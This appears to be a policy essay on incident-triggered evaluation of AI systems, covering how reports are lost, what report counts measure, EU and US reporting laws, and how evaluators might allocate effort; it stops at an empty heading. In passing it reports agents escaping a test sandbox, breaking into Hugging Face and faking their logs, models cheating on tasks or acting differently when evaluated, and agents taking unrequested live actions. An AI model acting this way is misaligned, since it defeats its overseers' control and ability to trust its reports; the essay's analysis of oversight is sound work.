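# Incident-triggered evaluation of deployed AI systems, and how reporting decides what gets examined

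## What incident-triggered evaluation is and how a report reaches an evaluator

Incident-triggered evaluation means testing or investigating an AI system because someone has reported that it caused harm or nearly did. Regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft have long worked from such reports. For AI, the practice is newer and mostly informal. Users complain, the company that made the system investigates, and occasionally an outside body does too.

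An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Laws and databases differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU's AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. A report is a record of an incident or near miss that reaches someone able to act on it. The developer is the company that makes an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A developer's report about its own system is a self-report. The trigger is the rule or unwritten judgement that determines which reports lead to an evaluation. Scrutiny is the effort evaluators then put into examining a system, in staff time,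 tests and access.

If evaluators choose what to examine based on reports, whoever controls the reporting has some control over that choice, and this causes most of the difficulties with incident-triggered evaluation.

### Testing before release, on a schedule, or after a report

Testing before release comes early enough to prevent harm, but testers have to guess what might go wrong. Evaluation on a fixed schedule, such as a yearly audit, detects changes made after release and covers systems that nobody has complained about. However, it costs as much for a trouble-free system as for a failing one, and a fault that appears just after one audit may go undetected until the next. Incident-triggered evaluation begins only after harm or a near miss, but the evaluators have some idea what to look for.

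Some faults escape testing before release because they are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. A developer who tests it with 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public then has ten million conversations with it a month, the fault will occur about a hundred times a month. Testers can improve their odds by looking for a particular fault, but only if they have thought of it.

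Tests can also miss faults for reasons other than rarity. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, note that developers run most tests in controlled settings and that the same system can respond differently to the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies that adapt a general-purpose model for their own products can introduce faults its developer never had a chance to test for.

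User reports can lead a developer to run a better test, as happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On April 16, 2026, the company shipped an instruction telling its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Users had been complaining about the tool since early March, at first because of other changes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the staff's own use of the product nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. While investigating, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. The harm was mild and the account is Anthropic's own, but the company ran the test that found the fault only because users had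 complained. OpenAI described a similar miss in 2025, after it released a version of its GPT-4o model that was too eager to agree with users. Its behavioural evaluations had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in trials seemed to like it.

Evaluators also follow reports because their resources are scarce. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, which Gailmard and colleagues compare with the $4 billion that Amazon alone invested in Anthropic. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 study of third-party audits, treats complaints as one way to direct scarce auditing effort and compares them to drug side-effect reports and databases of financial fraud complaints. Reviewing reports also takes resources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025)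 cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

### Six places where an incident can drop out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from an incident to a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The route to a regulator or to a developer's safety team is much the same.

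In an invented case, a clinic has put an AI assistant on its website to answer patients' questions. A patient on blood thinners asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the assistant's answer is yes. Four days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

Someone first has to detect the harm, which is easy when the patient is bleeding. If the assistant had instead told a thousand patients to wait a week too long before seeing a doctor, each might have got slightly worse without anyone noticing. Someone then has to connect the harm to AI. The hospital doctor writes "took ibuprofen" in the notes and does not ask who recommended it, and the patient may believe that a nurse typed the answer.

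Even if she makes the connection, there must be a record, and the clinic's software deletes chats after thirty days. If the transcript survives, someone has to disclose it, but the clinic's manager might apologise, waive the bill and tell nobody, so the developer never hears of the case. The patient might go to the local newspaper, which runs a short item in Portuguese, but capture fails because the editors of the incident database mostly read English. Or she might fill in the developer's feedback form, where her message may go unnoticed among complaints about lost passwords.

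The last filter is scope. If a pharmacist had stopped her at the counter, the event would have been a near miss, and a recipient who counts only actual harm would have discarded the report.

Losses compound across the six filters. If 80% of incidents survive each filter, about 26% survive all six (0.8 to the sixth power). If half survive each one, fewer than 2% do. The odds also depend on the kind of harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to get through involve sudden, dramatic, plainly AI-related harm to an English-speaking person with the means to speak up. Harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes, in a country where no journalist takes up the story, is among the least likely to get through.

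After a report has passed every filter, someone must still decide that it warrants an evaluation. Users began telling Anthropic in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, but the company didn't open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. During August, the share of requests to one model affected by one of the underlying faults rose from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour.

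### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports about a system is a product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting rate

Exposure is how much people use the system, measured in conversations, miles driven or decisions made. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that pass the filters and get reported. The equation holds by definition once someone has removed duplicates and false alarms.

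In the invented figures below, the number of reports doubles from ten to twenty in four different ways and stays the same in the last row.

| What changed | Conversations a month | Incidents per 10,000 conversations | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Use doubled | 2,000,000 | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| The system became twice as dangerous | 1,000,000 | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
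| People reported twice as readily | 1,000,000 | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Use quadrupled, the system became twice as safe | 4,000,000 | 1 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Twice as dangerous, half as readily reported | 1,000,000 | 4 | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |

An evaluator who sees only the final column cannot distinguish a system that is getting worse from one that is widely used. The last row is more troubling because its count would give no one a reason to investigate.

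Comparing two periods helps somewhat. The growth in reports equals the growth in exposure times the growth in the incident rate times the growth in the reporting rate. If the reporting rate has held steady, dividing the growth in reports by the growth in exposure gives the change in incidents per use. That assumption is doubtful, because one well-publicised case can teach thousands of people that a harm has a name and that there is somewhere to report it.

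Mengesha and colleagues used the example of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Using published usage figures and OpenAI's measurements, the researchers estimated that these harmful conversations grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7. All conversations in which users sought such support grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the proportion that were harmful fell by almost half. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the researchers' uncertainty model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. Even so, the sixfold rise in database entries could not have supported that conclusion by itself.

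### Who can report, and what each can see

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the data available after release into three kinds: where models are used, how people use particular applications, and what impacts and incidents have occurred. No single party has all of this data.

Developers see more of what their models produce than anyone else does. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers of monitoring: fast automatic filters on inputs and outputs, slower classifiers for conversations that the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. But developers mostly cannot see what happens after a conversation. The developer of the clinic's assistant might find the exchange about ibuprofen, but not the hospital stay. Developers may also need a user's report before they can examine their own logs. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when its engineers can read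 conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so in 2025 the company held records of the faulty answers that its engineers could not freely open.

Deployers know what the system was for and what their staff did with its output, but they cannot easily tell whether other deployers have the same problem. With agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, even the immediate effects may occur outside the deployer's organization. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of one agent passing infectious code or instructions to another. The first agent's deployer would not observe the damage.

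Users see the output and often its consequences, one case at a time. Victims may not be users, and a person refused a loan may never learn that software made the decision. A developer's staff can know about worrying test results or skipped procedures, but reporting them is risky, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that whistleblower laws often protect only reports of illegal acts. Releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not be illegal, so staff who report it may be unprotected.

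Outside researchers can deliberately test a system for faults. Bommasani and colleagues write that these researchers have numbers, diversity and independence that no in-house team can match, but that developers' terms of service often forbid such testing. Journalists can connect victims who do not know of one another, but they follow what is newsworthy. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage.

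Human reporters matter even where automatic monitoring is extensive. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents at generative-AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of them. Those incidents were failures in running a service, where monitoring is comparatively mature. The share that depends on people is probably higher for harms in a clinic or a household.

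### The case for and against relying on developers

The practical argument for making developers the main source of reports is that they hold the logs, can often reproduce a fault, and may each have records covering millions of users. Without them, a reporting system would depend on people who each see one case. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release.

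Reporting an incident can expose a developer to bad publicity, lawsuits and unwelcome investigations. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved, both developers and deployers, made to the US securities regulator. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For half the incidents, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before the event nor in its next filing. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which hurt the company itself, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on.

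These filings are meant to inform investors, and the rules on risk disclosure require companies to describe material risks, not list incidents. The 2% therefore doesn't estimate how much companies would report to a safety regulator under a legal duty, but it does suggest how little they volunteer when the harm falls on someone else. A legal duty would not guarantee reports either, since Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They favour compulsory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, and mention safe harbours, which promise reduced penalties for those who report early and fully, as one incentive. Developers' reports are useful on any of these views, but an evaluator can infer much less from the absence of a report than from a report itself.

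### Waiting for reports and searching for incidents

Gailmard and colleagues define adverse event reporting, the established name for such systems in medicine, as passive surveillance, in which an authority opens a channel and waits for reports. Bommasani and colleagues call the same arrangement "proactive" in their definition but later attribute its low cost to its "passive nature". "Passive" fits better, because the system relies on somebody else to notice the harm and report it, which is also why it costs little.

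Organisations can also search for harms instead of waiting for reports. A developer can run a new classifier over last month's conversations, a hospital can check its admissions for cases involving AI advice, and a government can survey the public. OpenAI measured its own traffic to estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, a figure that complaints could not have supplied. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms too private or diffuse for individual reports. Automated news monitoring, such as that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, falls between these approaches because it searches actively but relies on existing coverage. It misses incidents that no journalist wrote about.

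A developer that searches its logs for incidents will have more to report than one that waits for complaints, even if the first developer's system is safer. An evaluator therefore has to find out how each company obtained its reports before treating a higher count as grounds for an evaluation.

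## What the law requires to be reported and what a report sets in motion

Several laws now require developers to report AI incidents, but they deal much more with how to file a report than with what happens next. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to investigate its own system after certain incidents. California requires a state office to review the report. None of the laws below requires anyone outside the company to test the system in response to a developer's report.

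The table shows the law as of December 5, 2026. The American laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so only the largest models qualify.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Highest penalty | In force? | What follows a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The developer investigates; the authority must act within seven days |
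| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | The Commission may evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 | A state office reviews the report |
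| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 1, 2027 | A state office reviews the report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 1, 2027 | Yearly compliance audits from 2028, with or without a report |

The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires every frontier developer to report, but the attorney general can seek a penalty only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm O'Melveny describes California's penalty as one for large developers too. A small company that trained a frontier model could therefore fail to report without risking a penalty under either law.

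### Which duties already apply

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed most of the rules on such systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

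It is less clear whether the postponement covers the reporting duty in Article 73. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally have applied since August. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, and until they apply, a duty on the developers of high-risk systems binds almost nobody.

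The European Commission also had to give companies guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It missed that deadline, then published a draft that companies could comment on until November 7, 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have issued one.

Article 55 sets the EU reporting duty that matters now for the large AI companies. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

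In the United States, only California's law is in force. Pozza, Scott and White confirm in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's governor has signed the final version of the RAISE Act. It takes effect on the same day as the Illinois law.

### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event qualifies in any of four ways:

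- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

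Under New York's text, an incident is a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

The developer of the hypothetical clinic assistant would not have to report that its advice left a patient with a bleeding stomach, because the developer had not lost control of the assistant and the assistant had not deceived the developer. Bad medical advice is not on the list of reportable incidents, even if it harms a thousand patients. A developer also would not have to report the theft of its most powerful model until someone was hurt.

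The EU's definition of a serious incident has a lower threshold. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it includes serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A stomach bleed could qualify if the clinic's assistant was a high-risk system. If the assistant was also a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only for a breach of fundamental rights, and the bleed would fall under the rules for device makers.

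The European scheme deals poorly with harm that has several causes. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system and one event. In one of their examples, pricing algorithms at German fuel stations reacted to one another until prices rose, though no company had arranged it. In another, attackers split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks for Claude, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own.

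The same critique faults the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. The California and New York laws are better in this respect because both require a reporting channel that the public can use. The state offices must review developers' reports, but only "may" review the public's.

### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

During an internal test of their hacking ability in July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers. SB 53 had been in force for half a year. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

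Three of the four ways to qualify require actual harm on a scale that the breach did not reach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded from this that the breach did not qualify, and added that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the article leaves out the fourth way, the provision on deception. That provision's exclusion covers only tests designed to draw out deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing for hacking.

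Arnold and Llerena therefore examined the deception provision and found it uncertain whether the breach met any of its conditions. When they wrote, in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue than it was when Snow testified. It is harder to argue that the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", since it caused limited financial damage and injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition the most difficult to satisfy.

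They also object to the order of the law's requirements. A company has to decide whether an event shows greater catastrophic risk before it has to report the event to the state, but the state needs the report to find that out. This objection seems right, and it is strongest for unfamiliar events, where an outside evaluation would be most useful.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the think tank GovAI in September 2026. EU law may not have required the notice. The breach fits the European definition of a reportable incident only if the damage to Hugging Face counts as serious harm to property, or if the breach broke a law on fundamental rights.

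California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still opened an investigation and in November sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reported. The state could do this without a mandatory report because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the incident publicly. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

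### When the clock starts

How strict a reporting deadline is depends on its length and on what a company must know before it starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which stops it from extending the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Article 73 gives the developer 15 days from when it becomes aware of a serious incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does.

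None of these deadlines starts until the developer detects the incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even if such a tip had been reportable, the legal deadlines would have started only in September. A developer that monitors its systems poorly can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

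The deadlines are short, but a report can be filed before the diagnosis is finished. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one, and the California and New York laws let a developer amend its report.

### From a report to an evaluation

Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes the strongest link between reporting and investigation. After reporting, the developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

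This protection matters more for AI than for most products, because a developer can change a model's instructions within minutes and leave an outside evaluator with a system that no longer shows the fault. But it is thin, because the developer only has to inform the authorities before making the change. The article does not require the developer to wait for permission or keep a copy of the old version. The reporting provisions in California and New York contain no comparable rule.

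The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, up to a recall, under the EU's general rules on unsafe products. It must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. An authority may well test the system before choosing a measure, but Article 73 does not require it to.

For general-purpose models, the Act creates a route to outside evaluation that does not depend on the developer. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code. A developer that refuses access risks the same fines as one that breaks Article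 55.

Of the legal provisions here, these come closest to incident-triggered evaluation by an outsider. The panel may send an alert and the Commission may act on it, but neither has to. An incident report under Article 55 could prompt the panel or the Commission to look more closely, but these articles don't require an evaluation in response.

The 2026 amendments partly link incident reporting to model evaluation. Orrick explains that the AI Office now has sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It will receive those companies' serious incident reports directly. When a chatbot runs on its developer's own model, the office that receives the report will therefore also have the power to evaluate that model.

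American state offices receive much less to work with. The text of SB 53, as the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires four things in a report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether the developer was using the model internally

The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" what developers send. It may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the reporting section does not require it to question the developer, ask for logs or test anything. New York's wording is almost the same, but its office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including requirements to provide information after an incident.

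Outsiders cannot easily check whether California's reporting law is being followed. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, and the first anonymised annual summary is not due before January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California may also let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule does not require them to send the state anything. New York allows the same substitution but requires companies to send it copies of their federal reports.

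From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California's law nor New York's has a similar requirement. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviation and recommends improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the law requires incident reporting, an auditor could find an incident that the company had not reported. But the audit is annual and isn't triggered by incidents, and a company can meet all its paperwork requirements while its model has a dangerous fault.

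Kara argues for GovAI that current regimes do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the recent agent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the agents had entered and the developers' own announcements. OpenAI did tell the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU does not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Lowering California's threshold would solve only part of the problem, so Kara's remedies cover investigation and data preservation as well as reporting.

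### Federal demands without a statute

The US government has asked for more than the states require, but with less legal force. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord promising audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. The task force called this a duty and said it would not tolerate delays, but it did not specify any penalty, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*,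 a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. No general federal AI law backs the demand, so compliance appears to depend on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

In the same month, three federal agencies published guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than the states do. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count. The guidance defines near misses separately and opens channels for reporting both. It also calls for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. A company that did all this would seriously evaluate its own system, but the guidance is voluntary.

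Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of models designated by the Department of Commerce to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to his announcement, which the Gladewater Mirror printed. The duty would apply even if nobody had been hurt. Reportable activity includes attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders. More officials would learn of an incident, and sooner, but Moran mentions no duty to test the model in his announcement. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

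### How wide the duty should be

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended a limited reporting duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, emphasizes getting actionable information to the right people in time. Both positions reflect a reasonable worry that a broad duty would bring a small office so many weak reports that the important ones would go unread.

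Whether the worry is justified depends on how well the office can sort reports. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it can study 200 reports a year. A narrow duty brings in 20, of which 10 describe serious faults, and the staff study them all. A broad duty brings in 5,000, of which 100 are serious. If the staff pick 200 at random, they will study about four serious cases, fewer than under the narrow duty. But if rough sorting makes a serious report five times as likely to be picked as a trivial one, they will study about 18. The broad duty does better if the office can sort reports even moderately well, but a two-line summary may not contain enough information for that.

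The number of reports also depends on what counts as one event. Few companies train frontier models, so reports of agents breaking into other firms would probably be manageable. Near misses inside a laboratory could be far more numerous. Arnold and Llerena recall that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt required its own report, one company could send the office a year's worth of reports in a week.

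Arnold and Llerena would require only brief reports for a wide range of events, including those that caused no harm, and fuller disclosure for the narrow categories in today's laws. Companies could report many events periodically and in aggregate, since most uses of the information can wait for a quarterly summary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses such as finding new kinds of risk, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance. Companies would need to report more quickly when a model is still attacking someone's servers.

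California may soon widen its reporting duty. A state report published on November 16 recommends adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the proposal would also cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. State officials could order the shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and the Office of Emergency Services would then have to investigate, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The duty to investigate would follow from a shutdown order, so an incident that a company reported and contained itself would not trigger it. The legislature, which returns on December 7, would have to approve any of these changes.

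## Models of how reports direct evaluation effort

The reporting laws do not specify how an office should divide its staff when it has fifty reports about one AI system and ten about another. Evaluators who know the relevant probabilities can use search theory, the mathematics of searching for lost ships and aircraft, to decide. If they don't know these probabilities and go by the number of reports, they can end up examining the same systems repeatedly. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in policing.

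### The ideal rule

Evaluators should spend their next day on the system where they expect it to avert the most harm:

value of a day = p × q × H

Here p is the probability that the system has a serious fault, given the reports and any earlier tests, and q is the probability that a day of testing finds the fault if it exists. H is the harm that finding the fault would avert, which depends on how many people use the system, how badly the fault hurts them and whether the developer can fix it.

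Without H, this is a theorem. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a target hidden in one of several boxes. Each box takes a known time to search, and a search can miss the target. David Blackwell proved that the searcher finds the target soonest, on average, by always searching the box with the highest p × q per unit of search time and recalculating p after every failure. Looking only one step ahead is enough because each repeated search of a box is worth less than the one before.

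Suppose a shopping chatbot has drawn many complaints, and evaluators think it is 60% likely to have a fault. If it does, a day of testing has a 30% chance of finding the fault, which would prevent ten injuries. The expected benefit of a day of testing is 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8 injuries prevented. A medical assistant has drawn no complaints, and evaluators think it is 10% likely to have a fault. But if it does, a day of testing has a 50% chance of finding the fault, which would prevent a hundred injuries. The expected benefit is therefore higher, at 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 injuries prevented.

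The evaluators should therefore examine the medical assistant first. If they find nothing on the first day, the probability of a fault there falls to about 5.3%, and a second day is worth 2.6. If they find nothing on the second day either, a third is worth 1.4, and they should move to the chatbot. Finding nothing in one system doesn't make a fault in the other more likely, as it would in the box problem, because both systems may be sound.

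### What silence proves

Reports affect this rule mainly through p, and so does the absence of reports. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a fault that would have caused ten incidents by now. Each incident has the same chance r of being reported, independently of the others, and there are no false reports. By Bayes' rule,

P(fault, given no reports) = 0.2 × (1 − r)¹⁰ / [0.2 × (1 − r)¹⁰ + 0.8]

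Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a fault, and that the fault would cause ten incidents. If people report half of all incidents, all ten would go unreported about once in a thousand times, so receiving no reports lowers the probability of a fault to about 0.02%. If people report 5% of incidents, all ten would go unreported 60% of the time, and receiving no reports lowers the probability only to about 13%. At that reporting rate, the fault would have to cause about 135 incidents for the absence of reports to lower its probability to 0.02%.

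Evaluators seldom know the reporting rate. If they think 50% and 5% are equally likely, the correct calculation finds the chance that a fault would produce no reports at each rate, then averages the two chances. This gives a 7% probability of a fault, mostly because the rate may be only 5%. Using the average rate, 27.5%, would wrongly give 1%.

Search teams met the same difficulty after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Its two flight recorders carried beacons designed to give off sound under water, but ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later worked out where the wreck was most likely to be. They estimated that a ship passing within range had a 77% chance of hearing at least one beacon. The chance would have been 92% if the beacons failed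 independently, but they were probably mounted close together, and one blow could destroy both.

The wreck lay in the area that the ships had already searched. One recovered beacon made no sound when investigators connected it to a charged battery. Stone and colleagues had suspected that the beacons had failed and had drawn a second map that assumed both were dead. That map gave the wreck's location a high probability, and the 2011 search found the wreck within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a published comment, notes that searchers who had ruled out the area as already searched would not have found the wreck.

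A single cause can keep many AI incidents from being reported. If a clinic's software deletes every chat after thirty days, ten incidents there may be no more likely to produce a report than one. Evaluators can allow for this by estimating the chance that the whole reporting channel has failed. The search analysts did the same for the first six days of the hunt for floating debris, assigning a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. If there is a 70% chance that the reporting channel doesn't work at all and a 30% chance that it catches half of all incidents, the absence of reports lowers the probability of a fault only from 20% to 15%.

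### How a skewed count persists

Suppose evaluators divide their time solely in proportion to reports. Two systems are equally used and equally faulty, but users of system A are five times as likely to report a fault as users of system B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share reported | 50% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 10 |
| Evaluation days, out of 60 | 50 | 10 |
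| Further incidents found, at 0.5 a day | 25 | 5 |
| Total on file | 75 | 15 |
| Found per day of evaluation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratio in the file was 5 to 1 before the evaluation and is still 5 to 1 afterwards. The file now contains thirty incidents that professionals found themselves, so the ratio looks better supported. Another sixty days divided in the same way would again leave it unchanged.

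If the evaluators instead give all sixty days to the most-reported system, they find thirty more incidents in A and none in B. The totals become 80 and 10, which makes B even less likely to get attention in the next round, and the evaluators never examine it.

The last row of the table shows that the two systems are equal. Evaluators can see this only if they spent time on both systems and recorded how long they spent on each. Even then, ten days at B would give only a rough estimate of its rate, because chance alone could easily have produced three or seven discoveries instead of five.

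### The urn model

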